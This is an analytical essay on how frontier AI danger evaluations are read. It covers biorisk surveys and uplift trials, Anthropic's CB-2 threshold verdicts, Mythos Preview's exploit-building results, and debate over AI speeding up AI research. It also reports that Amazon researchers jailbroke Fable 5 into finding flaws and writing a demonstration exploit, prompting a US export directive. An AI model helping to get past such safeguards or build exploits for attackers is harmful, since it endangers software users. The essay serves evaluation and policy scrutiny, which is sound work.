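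Reports from 2026 address part of the criticism. For Astra, OpenAI said it based its threshold for hands-on laboratory knowledge on experts' answers, so anyone can check the model's score against it. But OpenAI has not explained why matching experts on written questions should be the point at which a beginner becomes dangerous. Reflection is unusually direct about the gap between test results and real harm, listing what its planning trial could not measure, including troubleshooting and whether the protocols would work at all.

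Newer tests can again leave it unclear how scores relate to real harm. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of two such tests. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the other, it invents methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory, and the descriptions explain why the abilities matter but give no score that would be cause for alarm. This is reasonable for a new test, as long as nobody later cites a middling score as reassurance.

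The criticism also applies less widely than it did. In 2025 companies used strong scores to argue that models were safe enough. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, so it is no longer making that argument about novices and needs less evidence. The demand for an explicit bar still applies in full to any model that a company places below the threshold.

### How much experts think a score matters

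Experiments stop short of an actual attack, so researchers have asked experts to estimate how test results relate to real harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts were asked to assume that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

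Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had already done it by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' forecasts implied that the risk was already five times the baseline.

The experts probably would not have stood by this estimate. Their median estimate was slightly lower, at 1.25%, for a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, which would be far more alarming than a high test score. Perhaps they assumed that an AI with that score would be formidable in every other way too, which o3 was not. The institute began a later survey, with a different group, after o3 had reached that score, and the median was again 0.3%. If anything, this figure should have been higher, because the later survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly.

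In the later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's results before they were known. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Completion of the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
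|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, although 17 people are too few to say much about virologists in general. Across the two surveys, experts greatly overestimated how long models would take to do well on tests, and also overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. Both errors would lead people to misjudge what a test score means.

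The survey also indicates roughly how laboratory results translate into danger. Respondents estimated the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of the model group completed the core tasks and the internet group stayed at 5%. A fivefold advantage for novices thus slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. If half of the participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

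Both answers are roughly what one would expect if about a third of the original risk rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest stayed the same. Survey medians do not really combine so neatly, but the proportion is plausible because the definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices, and because skilled attackers would need less help from a model. The risk also depends on barriers outside the laboratory. In the institute's earlier survey, two measures brought the 1.25% estimate back down to 0.4%: protection against people tricking models into answering dangerous questions, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders.

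The individual answers were much further apart than these medians suggest. A quarter of Parry and colleagues' respondents put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. If someone at 0.005% doubled their estimate after an alarming trial, it would still be a hundredth of what someone at 1% believed before the trial. Even the 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately disagreed widely about the risk, with an interquartile range of 0.01% to about 0.7%.

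Of the 65 people who answered again after the trial's results came out, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved noticeably closer together. By then people had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of that agreement may be deference to the group.

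## Relying on expert judgment when tests run out: novel weapons

Researchers can test whether a model helps novices make known biological weapons by watching people attempt harmless versions of the same laboratory work. A novel weapon has no established steps to imitate and no correct answer to grade against, so companies mostly have to rely on specialists' judgment.

Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, was able to test predictions about a new kind of biological threat because he knew that a report on it was about to appear. He asked biologists to predict the consequences before the report was public. Those who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not significantly more accurate than those who used only web search. But with about ten people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference (about 1.3 standard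 deviations). Opportunities for such tests are also rare, because researchers seldom know of an unpublished threat in advance.

CB-2, Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons, is about AI replacing world-leading specialists. Judging whether a model has reached it depends heavily on expert opinion. The threshold concerns well-funded teams, which could work for governments. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

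### Four verdicts of "not crossed"

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2, which still had its older wording about help for expert-backed teams. One reason was the model's poor sense of how complex an experiment should be, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card.

In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold either, but placed it "near the border" and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on a novel weapon and materially improve their chances of success. Under the April wording, that could have counted as crossing the threshold if the weapon was destructive enough. But the current wording requires the model to replace the specialist, which Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might be able to do in only a few areas.

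Two weaknesses weighed most against concluding that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. It recombined published ideas well but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It also showed poor strategic judgment, for example by carrying out plans despite flaws it had already noticed.

In September, Anthropic found "modest capability gains" in Mythos 5.1 and reached the same verdict, this time without describing the model as near the border. It still considered both weaknesses from June disqualifying and added two more: the model sometimes misstated the findings of published studies, and it made laboratory plans that ignored limits on space and staff. Some tests used an earlier version trained not to refuse, and Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version than in the final model, which modestly reduced its confidence in the result.

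Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, and Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the threshold either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable 5.2, is the same model with stronger biology and hacking safeguards. The decision is therefore about what the model can do, which is more than most users can access.

### Harmless stand-ins for a weapon

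To find out whether a model can replace a rare specialist, Anthropic has teams work on beneficial problems that require similarly rare knowledge. In June, the task was to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with someone skilled at using language models, and each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the disease or on resistance to it. The other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans.

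Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single test.

It repeated the task in September with five teams and Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists came out slightly ahead, although the graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. With only five or six teams in each round, the change in results is more likely due to chance than to the newer model being worse at making up for missing expertise.

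Anthropic evaluated Mythos 5.2 with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. A team with bacteriophage expertise submitted the best plan, but no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

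If a working day is eight hours, the teams using Mythos 5.2 did in two days what would otherwise have taken 15, so the model made them about 7.5 times as fast. The figure for Opus 5.5 would be about 4 times. But in June, graders had estimated that the crop plans would take an average of 72.5 days without the model, which implies that Mythos 5 made people 36 times as fast. Mythos 5.2 is surely more than a fifth as useful as Mythos 5, so the estimates must depend heavily on the task.

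Even on one task, graders are guessing how long the work would have taken without the model, because nobody did it that way. The June estimates ranged from 40 to 95 days. A longer estimate also doesn't necessarily mean better work, because an elaborate plan that would fail in the laboratory can take weeks to write.

The low feasibility scores look like better evidence that Mythos 5.2 falls short, but interpreting them requires knowing how a world-leading specialist would score in the same 16 hours without a model. If the specialist would also get 3 out of 10, the low scores would reflect the task's difficulty more than the model's limits, and the model might still be able to replace the specialist.

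### What a small panel can show

A panel of six teams can sometimes reveal a large effect. If specialist knowledge made no difference once every team had the model, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time. If specialist teams kept a small advantage, beating a generalist team 60% of the time, that figure would fall to about 11%, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If they won 90% of the time, it would be less than 1%. The June result is therefore strong evidence against a large remaining advantage for specialists, at least on this task, but it barely distinguishes a small advantage from none.

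Individual ratings are harder to interpret. In September, experts who had tried to develop dangerous scenarios with Mythos 5.1 rated its help from 0 to 4. A 3 meant its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and a third gave it a 0. The chemists' median is therefore 3 and their mean is 2, so the choice of average changes the result by a full level.

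Anthropic points out that no expert has yet rated a model at the level of a world-leading expert. For chemistry, this is weak evidence, because even if 40% of suitably qualified chemists would have given Mythos 5.1 that rating, a 4, there would be a 22% chance that none of three chosen at random would do so.

Small panels are much better at finding a specific failure in a plan than at showing that it has none. If one of three chemists identifies a fatal error, the plan would not work, whatever the other two think. But if none of them finds an error, a fourth might still catch one.

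Nobody on these panels finds out whether a design works, because Anthropic cannot safely build and test it. Specialists do not always predict laboratory success correctly, and the virologists' forecasts for the novice trial were too optimistic.

### More experts or better tests?

Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it had probably not crossed CB-2, but thought the verdict relied too much on a few people's subjective judgments. They noted that some of the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and argued that Anthropic should recruit more if it keeps relying on such exercises.

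Recruiting more experts would make the results less noisy but slow the process. The reviewers worried that these exercises would become impractical as models improve faster and companies have less time to test them, so they also wanted new automated tests aimed at the obstacles that keep people from causing catastrophic harm. As far as they knew, Anthropic had not introduced one for CB-2 since May.

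The reviewers also questioned whether an existing automated test brought out the model's full ability. In this test, people or models study data on genetic sequences, predict how other sequences will perform and design better ones. The human experts had up to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The reviewers valued the tokens at $50 and the experts' time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the experts had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

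Anthropic's results partly support this objection. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when it had 24 hours, two million tokens and write-ups of eight earlier attempts, although the write-ups may have helped more than the extra computing. But a higher score would probably not have changed the verdict, because the model had already matched the best of 57 people recruited from the top of the US job market with the smaller budget, and Anthropic considers such tests necessary but not sufficient for judging the risk.

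The reviewers' call for independent scrutiny addresses the verdict more directly. Outsiders had graded plans, and in June an outside panel had tested the model, but Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of whether its evidence on Mythos 5.1 justified its conclusion. At a minimum, the reviewers wanted a third party to see all the unpublished data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. SecureBio had done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports. Such a review would show whether specialists with no stake in the release draw the same conclusion from the full evidence, though it would not make three chemists' ratings less noisy.

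### How small steps could hide a crossing

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross CB-2, but complains that Anthropic does not say what higher number would have changed its verdict. He says such decisions are ultimately a matter of "vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. He sees a modest improvement in each area and writes that "the frog continues to boil". He thinks someone may eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and doubts that Anthropic's methods would reveal this in advance.

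A modest gain is reassuring only if the previous model was well below the threshold. In June, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 was close to it. Suppose the threshold is 100 points, Mythos 5 was at 95, and each later version added 3. Mythos 5.1 would reach 98, and Mythos 5.2 would cross the threshold at 101. Nobody has a scale this precise, and with panels as noisy as these, an evaluator could easily miss a 3-point gain.

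Frequent releases make this more likely. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which it also judged to be below CB-2. When a new model is not at the frontier, the company may skip expensive work, such as trials that compare people with and without the model, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. That is sensible for a single release, but doing so repeatedly could leave the main evidence out of date. Outside commentators cut back too. Because system cards now come out so often, Mowshowitz's review of the September models, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, focuses on what has changed.

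Anthropic has a partial defense, because the threshold's fixed 2023 baseline keeps the standard from rising with each release. Anthropic also checked whether the weaknesses it had found in June were still there, so its September verdict did not rest only on the small size of the gain. But readers need results from the same task, graded the same way, to tell how much models have improved since June. The crop exercise could have provided these, but the November results come from different scenarios.

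*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests adding levels below the main thresholds, based on how far a model reduces particular obstacles to making a weapon. A company would then have to respond to several partial advances instead of deciding each time whether the latest one was enough to cross a main threshold. This would make gradual progress more visible, but experts would still have to judge when an obstacle had shrunk, and they could miss small changes just as easily.

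### What experts notice that scores miss

The best argument for relying on experts is that a model can score highly on a test and still have serious weaknesses. On the sequence-design test, Mythos 5 predicted results better than 90% of the human participants did, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. But reviewers who worked with it for longer found that it preferred complicated designs to simpler ones that were more likely to work, and recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes. A company relying on the test alone might have concluded that the model could replace a top specialist.

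Experts can also notice when one weakness replaces another. In June, reviewers complained that Mythos 5 invented citations. Mythos 5.1 almost never did, so a test that counted fake citations would have shown the problem nearly solved. But the model sometimes misrepresented the findings of real studies, which only someone familiar with the field was likely to notice. The November card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2, such as citing loosely relevant studies and overestimating how original its ideas were.

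How much these failures matter depends on who is using the model. The threshold concerns a well-funded team, which would presumably include trained scientists. Anthropic found that people who know how to challenge Mythos 5.1 catch more of its errors, so a capable team might supply the missing judgment itself. It would have more trouble making up for the model's lack of original ideas. Anthropic says this lack persisted however hard testers tried to draw such ideas out.

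A list of weaknesses also doesn't show how good a model would have to be to replace a specialist. World-leading specialists misjudge papers and propose overambitious experiments too. Anthropic could ask some of them to do the same tasks without AI and mix their plans with the others before grading. If graders found the same faults about as often in the specialists' plans, those faults would be weak evidence that the model cannot replace a specialist.

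Such a comparison works only if the graders can recognize good work. In September, they could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', either because the plans were about equally good or because the graders missed the differences. Anthropic could find out which by planting errors in some of the plans and counting how many the graders catch.

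## Weighing rival readings of a model's hacking ability

A computer can check whether an attack on software works, unlike a design for a novel weapon, which nobody can safely test. Evaluators still reached different conclusions about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and withheld from the public. The system card attributes the decision to withhold it largely to the model's cybersecurity skills, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester (someone hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses). About 50 organizations got access through Project Glasswing, a program meant to let them fix important software before similar models became widely available.

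### Anthropic's case for restricting the model

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it by building a working attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could do both in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to.

Claude Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test version of Firefox lacked the browser's sandbox, a barrier that helps contain attacks, so these exploits could not have taken over an ordinary user's computer on their own.

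In another test, models tried to crash about 1,000 open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the crashes on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never got further. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

The researchers looked for unknown flaws by giving the model a program's source code, a place to run it and a short request to find a vulnerability. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that would let a remote attacker crash a machine. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. This matters because a tool that only experts can use would enable fewer attackers.

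Outsiders could check little of this at first. Developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let it prove later that it had those reports in April but do not prove that the flaws are serious.

### Four assessments

Three other assessments show how much the conclusion depends on the setup. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the British institute's tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines public evidence from many sources. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, tested whether small, cheap models could recognize the flaws Anthropic showcased. His company, AISLE, sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

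| Assessment | Targets | Tools and budget | Comparison | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Firefox's JavaScript engine, open-source projects, operating systems and browsers | Source code and a coding agent, without internet access; under $20,000 for 1,000 runs on OpenBSD | Mainly Opus 4.6 | A leap that justifies restricted access |
| AISI | Hacking puzzles and two simulated networks | Up to 50 million tokens per puzzle and 100 million per network | Opus 4.6 and other earlier models | Can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access |
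| Epoch AI | About 15 benchmarks, plus flaws disclosed by 21 organizations | Different for each benchmark | The trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 | A large jump in exploiting flaws, an unclear gain in finding them |
| Fort | Two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased | Only the relevant code, one request, no tools | Eight cheap models against Anthropic's published findings | Much of the analysis does not need Mythos Preview |

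These conclusions are more compatible than they seemed in the public argument. Fort did not test whether cheap models could build a working exploit, and Anthropic never denied that earlier models could find many flaws.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Most of the evidence suggests that Mythos Preview is better at exploitation than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's index, which mainly measures this skill, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It puts GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but two newer benchmarks show a clearer gap between the models.

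*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, the browser test on which OpenAI's Astra later scored 100%. Models had 300 turns per attempt, and the JavaScript engine's own sandbox was on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this with the same scaffold, though one did it twice with a proprietary one. On ExploitGym, which covers 898 flaws, models had two hours per task and the protections were off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts.

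The evidence about finding flaws is much more mixed. All eight models Fort tested, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, recognized a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one of them fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. But Fort had given the models the relevant section of code, and the OpenBSD prompt hinted at where the flaw was.

The security company Semgrep made the task more like the one Mythos Preview faced. In its *Needles and haystacks*, five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each got eight tries at finding the flaw in a whole file. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, none of them found either of the two flaws, and most attempts failed even when the researchers told the models which function to examine.

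AISLE then ran small models across an entire codebase with purpose-built software. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the models repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw and new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This answers the objection that someone had to select the code for the models, at least for the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE does not claim that they rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* makes a broader claim, but its standard is reproducing a finding or getting "meaningful traction" on it, which is easier than finding the flaw.

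Cheap models also raise many false alarms. When a reader pointed this out, Fort gave six of his models the FreeBSD code before and after its developers had fixed it, three times each. They spotted the flaw in the old version every time, but reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. If one function in 1,000 had a serious flaw and a model wrongly flagged two-thirds of the others, someone would have to sort through 666 false alarms for each real flaw. Recently repaired code probably looks more suspicious than most, but even a 5% error rate would mean about 50 false alarms per flaw. Fort replies that these false alarms are why the software around the model matters so much.

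Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That would still be a substantial practical gain when people have little time to check reports. Skill at exploitation helps a model avoid false alarms, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

More testing could settle much of this disagreement. Evaluators would need to give Mythos Preview and several cheaper models the same unfamiliar code from several kinds of software, the same budget and the best scaffold for each model, then count confirmed flaws and false alarms. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos Preview 15th of 17 setups by the share of one type of website flaw it found. But Semgrep graded Mythos Preview differently from the others, and the model was searching for many types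 of flaw at once. XBOW, another security company, found it substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible flaws, especially when it could read the source code.

### Earlier models, cheaper models and human experts

Some comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were based on an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI tested that version in April, and it completed the 32-step network takeover in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI tested the version that Glasswing partners were using. That version succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Anyone who said in April that the two models were about equal on this test was therefore right about the early version.

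Even the gap between six and three successes could be luck. If the two models were equally good and together succeeded in nine of 20 attempts, Mythos Preview would have at least six of those successes about 18% of the time. More runs would settle this cheaply. In three of ten attempts, the newer version also completed a second network, an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

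Whether a model has broken the trend in hacking ability depends partly on which estimate of the trend people use. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. A model that completed tasks five times as long as the best model could a year earlier would therefore be far ahead of the first trend but slightly behind the second. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

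Zvi Mowshowitz sees no break in the overall trend once he accounts for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. He still concludes in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model's hacking ability has reached a frightening level. Being seven months ahead of schedule does not by itself show whether a model is dangerous, because a model can cross a danger threshold through steady progress or remain below one after a sudden jump.

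XBOW considers GPT-5.5 probably the better choice for most purposes because it costs much less. This is useful advice for a company scanning its own code, but less reassuring about attackers, who might pay much more for an exploit that the cheaper model cannot produce.

The comparison with people is the least precise. AISI only estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to take over the network. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. Timed trials in which experts and models work on the same code would make this comparison much more reliable.

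Further tests cannot determine which baseline to use, however. As in biology, a model can look dangerous compared with what attackers could do without AI, yet add little to what they can do with the tools already available, which by then included GPT-5.5.

### Test networks without defenders

AISI's simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and lacked some common defensive tools. Mythos Preview also faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker could already reach, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The stronger results in May did not remove this limitation.

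Even modest defenses could make a large difference. Suppose a model always completes the 32 steps on an undefended network. If a defended network had an independent 5% chance of detecting each step, and detection ended the attack, the model would succeed only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 1% per step, it would succeed about 72% of the time. The model would get the same perfect score in both cases on a test without defenders.

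Some experimental evidence indicates that defenses help. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that AI agents defending a test network significantly reduced the success of an AI attacker. In a separate exercise, AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a copy of one of its own systems, with the same defenses and detection as the real one. Every model found something worth fixing. This shows that real defenses leave flaws for models to find, but not that the models could break in unnoticed.

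The strongest evidence that models can break into real systems is that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. This makes it hard to argue that such abilities exist only in simulations. But one break-in cannot show how often such attacks would succeed, or how Mythos Preview would have done against the same target.

AISI plans to build test networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which should narrow this disagreement. Results will still vary by target, because a bank with a round-the-clock security team and a small firm with an outdated server pose very different challenges to an attacker. The existing tests may already be realistic enough for the small firm.

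### Flaws and attacks since April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, says that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 such flaws in open-source software alone. Reviewers, nearly always from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. The model's severity ratings therefore need checking, though most of its reports were not false alarms.

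Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to developers, who had patched 75 (about 14%). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security expert Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and objected that the company was asking people to trust it without details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he advises AISLE.

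His complaint about secrecy is fair, since outsiders could not examine most of the findings. But the number of patches was low because developers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, many of the reports were recent, and some volunteer maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. A shortage of people to fix flaws makes those flaws more dangerous if attackers find them too, and it doesn't suggest that they are imaginary.

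Finding more flaws does not prove that the model is better, because spending rose as well. Epoch AI found that disclosures of serious flaws across 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. That comparison would be much more informative if Mozilla had spent the same amount on both models.

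The result that skeptics cite most often comes from curl, a data transfer tool used on billions of devices. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model had found only one flaw, and a minor one. He saw no evidence that it did better than the tools curl's developers had used before. Defenders of the model answered that curl was already one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, so there was little left to find.

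That defense later became harder to sustain. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that a new version of curl fixed 18 flaws, one of them 25 years old, that a community effort had found after the Mythos scan. AISLE's system found six of the 18. Mythos Preview evidently missed at least some flaws that other tools and people could find. This doesn't establish that the other tools are better, because the community may have spent far more time and money than was spent on the single scan. All 18 flaws were of low or medium severity, and nobody has publicly reported an attack exploiting any curl flaw.

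Anthropic's May update describes no attack in which criminals used Mythos Preview. This is weak evidence that the model was harmless, because only selected partners could use it. GPT-5.5 is a better test because it was released publicly, and its release did not lead to a catastrophe. That is evidence against the more alarming predictions about models at GPT-5.5's level, but Mythos Preview was considerably better at building exploits.

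So far, Anthropic looks right about exploitation, and its partners have found many real flaws. The skeptics also seem right that other models could already find many of these flaws, and that Anthropic's early evidence did not separate the model's skill from the money spent on it. Neither side can show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

### What would count as dangerous

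Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same test results. Anthropic worries about the period before defenders catch up, when a single working exploit could affect software that millions of people use. Fort puts more weight on defense, which more often requires finding and fixing flaws than exploiting them. He worries that exaggerating what only Mythos can do will discourage organizations from using the tools they already have. Vidoc Security argues that public models already have the abilities Anthropic points to, so restricting one model accomplishes little and defenders should prepare instead. Someone else could accept that premise and conclude that the public models also need restrictions.

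Anthropic's policy no longer had a written threshold for hacking, which would at least have shown which of these concerns was meant to decide the matter. Without one, critics could dispute whether the restriction was wise, but they had no standard to check it against.

### The June export directive

The U.S. government soon faced a similar question about the model's successors. On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5 to the public. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a license. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off access for everyone.

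Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official similarly said that another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter also raised the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models.

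Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later disclosed that the other company was Amazon. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The directive therefore began with a failure of safeguards, not with new evidence that the model was more capable than people had thought. But how much the failure mattered depended on what it let people do that they could not do with other models.

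Anthropic answered that the technique let them do nothing new. In its tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Fort had made a similar argument against Anthropic in April, and it had a similar limitation. Anthropic's tests show that the reported results were not dangerous, but they do not rule out that someone else could use the same technique to get something worse out of Fable 5. Anthropic maintains that the technique was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

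The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The reversal therefore doesn't show whether officials had accepted Anthropic's view of the model's ability or were just satisfied with the stronger safeguard.

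## Weighing evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

A working exploit proves that a model can attack a particular program, but there is no such direct proof that AI has sped up AI research, because that would require running the same company for the same year without AI. Evaluators rely instead on employees' reports about their own work, models' performance on long tasks, and how quickly new models improve on old ones. In 2026, Anthropic and METR repeatedly disagreed about what such evidence showed, although they mostly agreed about the danger.

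### A survey of 16 employees

In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, mainly because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic's models had already saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for such a researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

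Five of the 16 participants initially chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because the lowest answer in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as someone who saw a 1% chance. METR also thought 16 responses were too few, but called this a minor issue. More responses with the same answer options would still not have shown that the risk was very low.

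The survey's framing may also have influenced respondents. The safety level at stake was in the title, and respondents were told in an opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to rule that level in or out. The crucial question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

The follow-up conversations could have biased the result even if Anthropic put no pressure on anyone. Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied more risk, so it would have missed anyone who had misread the question in a way that understated the risk. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But it learned that one of the five employees never directly answered the question, and it objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

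METR objected more broadly that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing a whole researcher. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become much faster. An employee could then truthfully answer that the model was no substitute for a colleague, even though it was greatly accelerating research.

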